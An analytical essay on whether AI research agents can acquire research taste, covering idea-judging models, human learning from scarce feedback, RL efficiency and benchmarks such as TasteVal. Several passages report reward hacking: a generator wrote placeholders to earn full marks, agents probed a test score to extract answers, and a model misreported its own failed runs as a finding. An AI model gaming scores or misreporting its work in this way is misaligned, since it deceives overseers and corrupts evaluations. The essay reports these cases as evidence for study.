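*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) used 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. Its trained model has only 8 billion parameters but scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. Many of the pairs compare results from different papers, which Wen and colleagues avoided because the papers may have used different settings.

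Models without such training do only a little better than chance. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026), two models picked the better of two machine learning programs 61.5% and 58.8% of the time. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models propose and rank 415 experiments, then had a separate system attempt all of them. The experiments the models ranked first were more likely than random picks to be the ones AI auditors valued most. But Kanke couldn't show that they were better than the experiments each model had proposed first.

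Models that judge research also tend to be more accurate when they answer without writing out their reasoning. Mule and colleagues' model scored 71.35% when it reasoned first. In Wen and colleagues' tests, training on written reasoning left accuracy at about 48%. In Gong and colleagues' management test, accuracy was 40.3% with reasoning and 59.2% without it. If this holds generally, developers will have to choose between the most accurate judge and one whose reasoning they can inspect for shortcuts.

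This signal rewards winning on benchmarks, so it doesn't show whether the question was worth asking or whether the result would hold in a larger model. But researchers can check it at any time by running the experiment. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), for example, tests forecasts against 72 new training runs of a small language model. Jaffe and Sherburn also test predictions of experiments' scores, and point out that an accurate forecast saves researchers from having to do a run.

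### Comparing proposals with what researchers did next

The signals so far apply to one idea or one pair of ideas at a time. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared whole collections of ideas. They gave agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with the papers people published in those areas in 2026.

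A language model broke each paper and proposal into its type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and checked which parts matched. Rare matches counted for more. Human papers rarely match each other closely, so Zhong and colleagues used the overlap among the 2026 papers as the human level. The agents reached about 18% of that level on ideas and 26% on the literature they cited. They matched human papers much more often on problems and motivations than on concrete approaches and plans. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap.

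Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to those that no human paper resembled, which suggests that the low match wasn't due to the agents having good ideas that people had missed. But the models included cheap ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and stronger models may do better. The human researchers also had an advantage because they could react to what happened in 2026.

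This is attractive as a benchmark because each year's papers provide a new test that no model could have memorized beforehand. Using it as a reward would be risky, because an agent would get the most reward for proposing what other researchers were about to do anyway and almost no reward for a good idea that nobody else would have had.

### Filtering ideas and training on the judge's scores

A mediocre judge can be quite useful for choosing among existing ideas. If true merit and the judge's scores both follow bell curves, the share of pairs the judge gets right is

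accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) ÷ π,

where ρ is the correlation between score and merit. An accuracy of 64%, about what Wen and colleagues' system achieved on unpublished ideas, corresponds to a ρ of about 0.43. The best of 100 ideas is on average 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical one. The idea that this judge likes best would be about 0.43 × 2.5, or 1.1 standard deviations better, which is a good return for a judgement that costs almost nothing.

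Training an idea generator on the same scores is riskier, because the generator can move towards ideas unlike any the judge has seen. The correlation can then fall, so the formula no longer applies. *Debate as Reward* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which the judge could see the abstract of a real paper on the question and rewarded ideas that used a similar method. The generator learned to write placeholders instead of ideas. The judge filled in the missing idea itself, found that it matched the abstract, and gave full marks. In response, the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions and had several AI agents deliberate. Goel and colleagues' plan grader also became less reliable during training, though less severely.

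Developers can repair a judge by collecting new labels for the ideas that the generator now produces. Getting a label from an experiment can take as little as 25 minutes per idea, if a small model is enough to test the idea. Reviews take months and citations take years, by which time the generator will be producing different ideas.

Expert preferences are the most practical signal for ideas that no quick experiment can test. Scoring and discussing 92 pairs in *TASTE* took about 90 hours of researchers' time. At that rate, 6,000 pairs, the number Wen and colleagues trained on, would take roughly 6,000 hours, about as long as maintainers spent writing FrontierCode's original tasks. A leading AI company could easily afford this. It would be harder to find enough pairs on which good researchers agree, and to keep finding them as the generator's ideas become less like those the researchers have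 judged before.

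## What human researchers show about learning from little feedback

Wen and colleagues trained their judge on 6,000 pairs of methods. No human researcher finishes anywhere near 6,000 projects, but some develop excellent taste anyway. This suggests an argument that scarce rewards needn't hold research agents back:

1. A researcher finishes perhaps a few dozen projects in a career.
2. Some researchers become very good.
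3. So people can learn research from a few dozen final rewards.
4. So scarce rewards are no barrier in principle to an AI system learning it too.

The first premise is about right. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. Their fitted curves imply that a typical physicist had written 28 to 37 papers. They counted only papers in the *Physical Review* journals, so the real number is higher, but many of those papers had several authors. The third step is much weaker, because it assumes that people learned from the final rewards rather than from something else.

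### The feedback a doctoral student gets

Suppose a doctoral student completes four projects in five years. Nobody counts all the feedback such a student receives, but a rough guess might look like this:

| Feedback | Assumption | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Final verdicts | Four projects that succeed or fail | 4 |
| Experimental results | Two a week, 48 weeks a year | 480 |
| Supervisor's comments | 45 meetings a year, five useful comments each | 1,125 |
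| Reviewers' comments | Six submissions, three reviews each, five comments per review | 90 |

If this guess is right, the researcher gets more than 400 other pieces of feedback for each final verdict, and many are more informative than the verdict. A verdict of success or failure carries at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. A supervisor can point out that she tuned her own method more carefully than the baseline, so she learns what went wrong and how to fix it.

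She learns most from experimental results when she has predicted them. If she expected a change to lower the loss by 0.10 and the loss fell by only 0.02, she has learned something about how models work, even if the project eventually fails. An AI agent gets the same results and can make the same predictions. But these results mostly improve her experimental taste. To learn which problems to choose, she has little besides the four verdicts and other people's opinions.

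The argument holds only if the four verdicts were enough for her to learn from by themselves. If she learned mainly from the other 1,700 or so items, her example shows only that someone can learn research from few final rewards and plenty of other feedback.

### Whether researchers get better with experience

If final verdicts taught researchers much, their later work should be better than their early work. Sinatra and colleagues found no sign of this when they measured each paper by its citations after ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. The most successful physicists' average citations rose over their careers, but the rise looked the same after the team shuffled each person's papers at random, so they attributed it to higher output rather than greater ability.

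Their model of a paper's citations is

citations = Q × p,

where p is the luck of the project and Q is the scientist's lasting ability to turn projects into influential papers. Q varied widely between people. Three physicists with about 100 papers each had values of 10.0, 3.3 and 1.5. But it hardly changed within a career. Among 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, 95.1% had no more difference between the first and second halves of their careers than chance would produce. *All downhill from the PhD?* (2020) even reports that the citation impact of long-term US researchers falls steadily, from above the national average to below it.

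The evidence on Q should be read cautiously. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) argues that a constant Q can't describe how impact changes within a career, and *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) finds that the timing of a researcher's best paper isn't random around tenure. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) shows that scientists copying each other's references could produce much the same differences between them even if they were equally talented. Senior researchers may also choose less fashionable problems. Estimating Q to within 10% takes about 20 papers, so Q couldn't reveal rapid improvement during a doctorate.

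Still, this is decent evidence that researchers improve little from decades of final verdicts. Most seem to reach their level early, either because they learn quickly or because they started there. This counts against the claim that they learned from final rewards, but it supports the argument's conclusion, since people apparently become good researchers after even fewer final rewards than the argument assumed.

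### Mentors, selection and evolution

Mentors are another possible source of skill. *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships* recounts interviews showing that most American Nobel laureates chose their mentors carefully. Many had worked under another laureate, generally before either had won the prize. But talented students and good mentors seek each other out, so this doesn't show that the mentors taught them much.

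*Peer Effects in Science* avoids this problem by studying the Nazi government's dismissal of science professors, which changed the quality of departments for reasons unrelated to their students' talent. The quality of the local faculty strongly affected doctoral students' outcomes but had no effect on other professors' productivity. This fits the idea that researchers do most of their learning early. But better faculty may also have helped students find jobs and collaborators, so the effect may not be entirely due to skill.

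Mentors seem to pass on something more general than knowledge of a topic. Brian Uzzi, who studies mentorship, told Kellogg Insight that students do best when they apply their mentor's tacit knowledge, the know-how that is hard to write down, to something new. Researchers also hear about their colleagues' failures, which published papers mostly leave out. In *How Mentoring Networks Shape Early-Career Grant Success*, Setiono, Ho and Lambert (2026) found that recipients of US career development grants relied on several mentors, and that research mentors in particular were associated with publications and further grants. The study relied on the recipients' own reports.

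Selection could explain some of the rest. If ability followed a bell curve and nobody ever improved, the best of 1,000 researchers would still be about 3.2 standard deviations better than average. A company could train many versions of an agent and keep the best, but it would need a lot of feedback to tell a good version from a lucky one. Selection also can't explain how people learn the skills that even average researchers have, such as tuning a baseline.

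Evolution might have supplied part of people's ability to learn from little feedback. In a late 2025 interview with podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that evolution probably gives people a large head start in vision and movement. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them in the same way, so he infers that people have a better learning algorithm. This is plausible but not conclusive, because mathematics may draw on much older abilities, such as reasoning about causes and learning from others.

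*The data black hole at the center of AI* says that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store the parameters of a leading AI model. On this view, evolution gave people a way to learn and something to optimize, but each person still has to acquire the knowledge.

### How little a rollout teaches

Current reinforcement learning looks wasteful by comparison. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, described it to Patel, in *AGI is still a decade away*, as "sucking supervision through a straw", because all the work in a rollout yields a single score. He said a person would never make hundreds of attempts at a problem, and would think afterwards about which parts had gone well. Sutskever also said that each rollout teaches the model relatively little.

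*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Toby Ord, Oxford AIGI, 2025) compares how much information a model gets per token in pretraining and in reinforcement learning. In pretraining, each token gives the model up to 16 bits at first and about 3 bits later. In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail reward gives at most one bit for the whole rollout, which may take 10,000 tokens for a mathematics problem and perhaps a million for a long agent task. On these figures, pretraining provides 30,000 to 3 million times as much information per token.

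One bit is also the best case. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information per attempt is

H = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p).

Learning whether a project succeeded gives an average of 1 bit of information when the probability of success is 50%, but 0.08 bits when it is 1%. An agent that finished one project a month and succeeded 1% of the time would get about one bit a year from these results.

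Ord also estimates, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, that it takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much computing when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data behind such estimates are thin. Low information per rollout also wouldn't explain the poor scaling by itself, because a constant handicap increases the computing needed for every gain without making later gains harder than earlier ones.

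The number of bits of feedback doesn't fully explain how much a model learns. DeepSeek's run made its model far better at competition mathematics, yet if each reward was simply right or wrong, the 5.3 million attempts provided at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. At 3 bits per token, pretraining gets that much from about 15 novels.

### Background knowledge

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) attributes this to the relevance of the information. Every reward concerns the task itself, while most of what a model learns from predicting text is unrelated to any particular task. Ord concedes that this difference could make his comparison matter much less. The essay adds that models learn less from imitating their own successful rollouts than from the rewards, even though imitation provides information on every token.

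A few well-chosen bits of feedback are enough only if the model is already close to having the skill. Thirty bits can pick one option out of a billion, but the right option has to be among the billion. Reinforcement learning from scratch needed enormous amounts of play to master simple video games that a person can pick up in minutes, because the person already knows how to see and act. Karpathy similarly calls pretraining a "crappy evolution" that gives reinforcement learning a starting point. If pretraining supplies the background that a new doctoral student brings, the argument from human researchers applies fairly well to models.

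But pretraining is a very inefficient way to acquire that background. *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. Counting sensory data would narrow the gap, but blind and deaf people get much less of it and are just as intelligent.

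Larger models need less data, but not by nearly enough. The Chinchilla scaling law has the form

L = A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28 + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the amount of data. When a developer divides computing optimally between the two, the first term is about 0.82 times the second. An infinitely large model would remove the first term entirely, so the second could grow to 1.82 times its size without raising the loss. That would cut the data needed by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5.

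Models also learn in context, using the text they are given without changing their parameters. Patel compared the two kinds of learning in the interview with Karpathy. One version of Llama 3, Meta's language model, can store about 0.07 bits in its parameters per token of training text, but it uses 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in its context, about 35 million times as much. Storing text isn't the same as learning from it, but an agent can read a surprising result and immediately change its next experiment, much as the doctoral student does. When the project ends, the agent loses what it learned unless it kept notes or a developer trains on the record.

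### Value functions

A value function estimates, part-way through a task, how well the task will turn out:

V(s) = the expected final reward from situation s.

An agent can then judge a decision by the change in V that follows it, without waiting for the task to end. Sutskever gives the example of a chess player who loses a piece and knows at once that something went wrong. Similarly, an agent that concludes after a thousand steps that an approach is hopeless can immediately become less likely to choose it again.

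In the earlier example of a research programme with 1,000 decisions, an agent needed about 7,800 programmes to judge a single one-point decision from the final score. With a perfect value function, it could judge all 1,000 decisions from one programme, because the estimated value would rise by half a point after each good choice and fall by half a point after each bad one.

But a value function that perfectly identified good research choices would amount to excellent research taste, so the difficulty moves from training the agent to training the value function. Human value functions can also be badly wrong, as they were when Minsky and Hinton dismissed backpropagation.

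Value functions have so far done poorly for language models, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports that simpler methods like DeepSeek's beat them. Another option is to have a language model grade each step of a solution, but Karpathy warns that the agent will learn to get high grades for bad work. In one case, a model's solutions trailed off into "dhdhdhdh" and still got full marks. He thinks such training may work for 10 or 20 training steps but not for 1,000. Sutskever, however, expects value functions to make reinforcement learning much more efficient, though he thinks anything they achieve is possible without them, only more slowly.

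### Possibility without a method or a date

AI companies can often afford inefficient learning. A company pays to train a model once and can then use it in billions of sessions, so it can buy far more practice than any human could get through. This works for coding, where companies can buy more practice tasks. It works less well for choosing research problems, because more money can't much shorten the wait to find out whether a long research programme succeeded. Copying humans' learning efficiency would therefore be most valuable in research.

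Sutskever considers people proof that machines can learn from little feedback. He seems right, since a brain is a physical system and some brains learn to do excellent research from very few final rewards. But he told Patel that he couldn't discuss the method he had in mind, and that neurons may do more computing than people think. Nobody knows how much of a good researcher's skill comes from mentors and how much from a better learning algorithm, so it's unclear which of these an AI would have to reproduce. And people's ability to learn this way doesn't show how soon machines will match it. Researchers in 1960 already knew that brains could learn to recognize objects, but took about fifty more years to build a network that did it well.

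## How well research agents do with and without a clear score

Nobody knows how to copy the way people learn research from so little feedback, but researchers can already test how much today's agents depend on a clear score. The most detailed test with a score is TasteVal, the benchmark on which Claude Opus 5.5 beat human experts.

### What TasteVal tests

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight research problems about text and images, such as choosing pretraining data, modelling human preferences and making a model resist adversarial prompts. They keep the problems secret so that models can't train on them, but published a similar problem that they didn't use. In it, the researcher picks 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small model on the selection, and the score is the model's average loss across the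 languages.

The pool has 1.21 billion tokens of German but only 12 million of Zulu. An equal share for each language would be about 55.5 million tokens, so the researcher has to either repeat the Zulu text more than four times or give Zulu a smaller share. She also has to identify the junk pages and choose the order in which the model sees the rest. Nobody can grade these choices in advance, but the final loss is a clear score for all of them together.

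Jaffe and Sherburn separate research taste from coding skill by splitting the work between two agents. The researcher, either the model being tested or a human expert, describes each experiment in words, reads a report of the results and decides what to do next. Claude Opus 4.8 does all the coding and must follow each description without adding its own ideas. One AI monitor rejects descriptions that leave research decisions to the coder, and another rejects reports that contain advice. The researcher sees a validation score after each experiment, but the final result comes from a separate test set.

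This division doesn't seem to have held the models back. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs itself, its result was almost the same.

Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, with six attempts per task. They also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each expert was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field first, and couldn't use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline, so a model that beats it has done better than the best of about three specialists.

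### How the compute multiplier works

The main result is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = expert's hours to reach a score ÷ model's hours to reach the same score.

The expert and the model rarely finish with the same score, so the comparison uses the worse of the two final scores. The worse attempt counts as taking all 40 hours, and the better one counts as taking only the hours it needed to reach that score. The multiplier is the expert's hours divided by the model's. If the expert finishes at 1.0 and the model reached 1.0 after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2. If the model finishes at 0.6 and the expert reached 0.6 after 10 hours, it is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25.

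Jaffe and Sherburn average results across attempts and tasks with a geometric mean, which multiplies n values together and takes the nth root. A model that is twice as efficient as the expert on one task and half as efficient on another therefore scores 1, where an arithmetic mean would give 1.25.

Jaffe and Sherburn compare each model with one of three references from about the same time (GPT-4, the experts or Claude Opus 5.0), then convert the result to a multiplier relative to the experts. If they compared every model directly with the experts, all attempts that end below the expert's first result would get the same multiplier, and a model would get no credit for going beyond the expert's best. For example, if a model is twice as efficient as the Opus 5.0 reference, and that reference is 1.5 times as efficient as the experts, the model's multiplier is 3. The conversion rates vary as much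 as ninefold between tasks, which adds to the uncertainty.

The table also gives each model's final score, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1.

| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
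| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |

Of these models, only Opus 5.5 is clearly more efficient than the experts. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier often varies by orders of magnitude between tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any one model's estimate.

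### Fast gains in efficiency and slow gains in scores

Since the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3.0 months (95% interval: 1.7 to 5.0 months), compared with every 14.0 months before that. Final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no statistically significant acceleration.

Both trends can be true because work on a fixed problem has diminishing returns. The easy improvements come first, so by the end even a slightly better score can take many hours of work. Suppose an expert's score rises by 0.15 each time the hours double, and reaches 1.0 after 40 hours. A researcher who is twice as efficient reaches 1.0 in 20 hours and 1.15 in 40. One who is four times as efficient reaches 1.30 in 40 hours, so quadrupling the compute multiplier raises the final score by only 30%.

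The real numbers roughly fit this. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose about eightfold, or three doublings, and the final score rose by 0.44, or about 0.15 per doubling of the multiplier. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the score rose by 0.48, at about the same rate per doubling, but that gain took 30 months and the later one took less than a year. So by this rough comparison, final scores have also sped up in points. Their growth looks steady only when measured in doublings of the score, because going from 0.7 to 1.4 takes many more points than going from 0.2 to 0.4.

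The compute multiplier better measures how much faster a company could get results from its existing chips, so Jaffe and Sherburn use it in forecasting models, where it makes the predicted dates earlier. Final scores are more useful for judging whether agents find better methods than people do, and Opus 5.5 has only a small lead in those scores.

### Hiding the score

In the main test, the agent could check its progress against a reliable score after every experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn also made versions of four tasks in which they gave the agent no validation data, scores or scoring program, and told it only that a hidden score existed.

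| Model | Multiplier with the metric | Multiplier without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |

Both multipliers fell by at least half, but with only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. Opus 5.0 could have kept anywhere from 19% to 104% of its multiplier. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts they were measured against had the metric.

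If the drop is real, it is smaller than it sounds, because a multiplier that doubles every three months makes up for a halving in that time. The older and newer models also lost similar proportions, so there is no sign that progress is slower when the metric is hidden, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

Both models built their own tests in almost every attempt. Opus 5.0 often made them from public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and its tests often predicted the hidden score poorly. Making a good substitute for a missing metric is an important research skill, and the newer model seems to be better at it. Still, both models had a known problem and a definite final score, which an agent that has to choose what to study lacks.

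Models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was more than noise. The strongest experts measured the variation between identical runs in their first experiment, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. This can't have hurt its results much here, since its estimated multiplier was still 1.72, but Jaffe and Sherburn had chosen tasks with little noise. The habit would do more harm in research where the noise is as large as the improvements.

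Models are also getting better at predicting results. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main test, given the earlier experiments in the same attempt. They divided each error by the typical change between consecutive scores in that attempt. Guessing that the score won't change gives an average error of 0.608. Repeating some experiments with new seeds suggested that noise would give even a perfect forecaster an error of at least 0.211.

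The best models have closed about half of this gap. Guessing the best score so far, which takes no understanding of the experiment, would close about 12%. The error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year, so better prediction probably doesn't explain the sudden acceleration in the compute multiplier. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

### Whether this is taste

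TasteVal measures only experimental taste, but Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, describe its result more loosely, as a doubling every three months in AI's ability to direct its own research. The distinction matters because in their own political science test, the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

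One might also object that the winning entries were not very original. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes. "Tuned" submissions follow an existing recipe, "composed" ones combine published parts, "modified" ones change the structure of a part, and "invented" ones contain a part not found in the literature. None of the 540 was classed as invented, nor were any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient attempts.

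The human experts didn't invent anything either. Their submissions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. The models' more efficient attempts also tended to contain more composed and modified work. So on these tasks the best models are doing much the same kind of research as the experts, only faster. If taste is essentially the ability to invent, then 40 hours on one chip is too little to show it, in people or in models. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress may slow if further gains require new ideas.

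They also acknowledge that tasks with one chip and quick scoring are easier than research at a leading company. They rate their own tasks an average of 7.5 on a 16-point messiness scale, compared with about 3.7 for an earlier set of tasks from METR, but the kinds of messiness their tasks lack are among the most important in frontier research.

The test may also understate the models' abilities in other ways. An expert attempt cost $9,123 on average, about 30 times as much as an attempt by Opus 5.5, so a company could run many copies of the model for the price of one expert. Jaffe and Sherburn also did little to optimize the software that runs the agents.

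### A winning method that did not scale

Anthropic has tried something similar on a problem from AI safety research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), set agents to work on training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The problem is meant to resemble people supervising AI systems that are smarter than they are. It has a clear score, called the performance gap recovered:

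score = (student's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy).

If the weak model gets 60% right, and the strong model would get 80% after training on correct labels, a student that gets 75% scores 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods for predicting which chat replies people prefer, and their best score was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The comparison favored the agents, which worked for 800 hours in total and could invent new methods. They could also submit answers to the test as often as they liked, so they were optimizing against it.

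The agents exploited the scoring system in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Some tried many random seeds, kept the model that happened to score best and used it to train the next one. Others extracted correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score went up. Limiting submissions stopped these tricks only when agents were allowed around ten in hundreds of hours.

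Wen and colleagues therefore took two methods found on the chat data and tried them on mathematics and code, allowing new hyperparameters but no changes to the methods themselves. The best method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse there.

The test at larger scale was less encouraging. All of the agents' experiments had used a strong model with 4 billion parameters. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method needed the model's initial preferences between two replies to be informative, and they were too weak. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't extract these preferences well enough, so a better attempt might succeed. They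 also tried only one method at this scale, and it wasn't the one with the highest score. Still, one would expect this result if agents optimize a small experiment very well and pick up features of it that larger models don't share.

People also contributed some of the judgement. The agents did much better when the researchers gave each one a different, loosely described starting direction. Without these, they soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the model train on its own predictions. Based on this, Wen and colleagues question the importance of taste and suggest that trying a wide range of ideas may be enough if only results count. That is plausible when each idea takes a few hours to test and a program can pick the best one, but trying many ideas doesn't help much when nobody can tell which is best.

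### Research questions without a score

*ResearchGym* (February 2026) shows that agents could fail badly even with a score. The benchmark kept the data, scoring code and baseline methods from five published papers but removed the new method each paper had proposed. An agent running GPT-5 beat the baselines in only one of 15 attempts. GPT-5 was also weak on TasteVal, with a multiplier of 0.12, so older failures on open-ended research may have been due as much to weak models as to missing scores.

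Kirgis and colleagues ran a better test of what happens without a score by commissioning papers from newer agents. In their method, called a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the same question as an unpublished study, so it can't look up the answer. The original researchers then mark the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. They can judge it in unusual depth because they have spent months on the question.

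Claude Opus 4.8 wrote both papers, and the reviewers gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' starting ideas were good and closely resembled the directions the original researchers had taken. But the agents tested them on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up, saw no effect, and presented this as a substantial finding. They designed the experiments poorly and then interpreted the results poorly, and no error message would have revealed either mistake.

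The agents also gave up early. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours of a six-day project and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to spend it. This weakness would not have shown up in TasteVal, where agents have to keep going until their time or computing runs out.

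These failures occurred even though the agents had plenty of feedback. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. Across dozens of revisions, the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents identified the papers as not good enough but couldn't work out how to fix them. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that the team disagrees about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become too committed to their early conclusions to use the criticism.

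Opus 4.8 came close to the best human experts on TasteVal, with a multiplier of 0.84, so model strength alone doesn't explain the contrast. But the human standards also differed, since the experts on TasteVal typically worked for 67 hours and the original papers took months. Some of the contrast may come from the length and ambition of the projects rather than the missing score.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI, which could have influenced the study. Mild bias probably doesn't explain marks this low.

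A reader of their essay also objected that budgeting time and deciding when work is finished may depend on the software around the model as much as on the model. Kirgis and colleagues had partly tested this by repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software, and found nearly all of the same failures. However, neither model is among the best now, and nobody has yet published the same test with Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2.

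### Everyday research at Epoch AI

Epoch AI has tested newer models on its own staff's work. In the first round, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff listed what they would expect of a human employee's work, and a model's score was the share of these requirements it met. Only a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand over the task.

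*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that called for judgement. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning these into usable experiments.

In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' answers so tightly that 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The code ran and the count was correct, so both would have passed an automatic check. To catch the error, a researcher would have had to question why so many answers were missing.

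Progress on these tasks has been quick but uneven. Epoch AI had already dropped a chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported scores of 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Two Claude models matched the standard of an outside contractor at analysing a data centre, but no model met the standard for employees on any task.

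On the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) also concludes that it cannot yet do so, based on early evidence from another Epoch AI test. Hong found that models preferred their own work to better work by people. An agent with that preference would judge its own research poorly, and training it on its own judgments could make the problem worse.

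## Whether AI research speeds up before agents can judge open questions

AI companies may be able to speed up their research a lot before agents can judge open questions. People can keep choosing the problems while agents write the code, run the experiments and fix what breaks. The argument's fourth premise is that automating research requires judgement that training on checkable tasks doesn't develop. If research can become several times faster without that judgement, the premise matters much less, even if replacing researchers entirely does require it.

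In *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, Daniel Paleka accepts that nobody really knows how to train taste, but argues that a company can still shorten the wait between having an idea and seeing a result by automating the ordinary work in between. Agents can turn loose instructions into code, launch experiments, look for bugs and odd data, and alert researchers when a run goes wrong. This work takes up a lot of researchers' time, and companies can train agents for it directly because they can score it or record their own staff doing it. Paleka concludes that testing whether agents can do whole projects alone is a poor way to find out how fast a company is accelerating.

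OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes much the same division of labour. In September the company announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers now write code faster and run more experiments. People still set the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

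Agents also fail for reasons other than poor taste. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures from November. Agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of tasks involving complex inference code, the software that runs a trained model. Such code is fairly easy to test for speed and correctness, so better training may well fix these failures.

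Anthropic has reported even larger gains in engineering. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged*, Anthropic asks each new Claude model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, though this doesn't speed up research as a whole by the same factor.

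### The bottleneck calculation

Suppose a project takes a researcher 40 hours, half of it implementation and half everything else. If agents make implementation ten times as fast, those 20 hours shrink to 2, and the project takes 22 hours. The whole thing goes 1.8 times as fast. Even if implementation took no time at all, the project would still take 20 hours, so she could never go more than twice as fast. In general,

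speed-up = 1 ÷ (u + (1 − u) ÷ s),

where u is the share of the original time that AI does not speed up and s is how many times faster the rest becomes.

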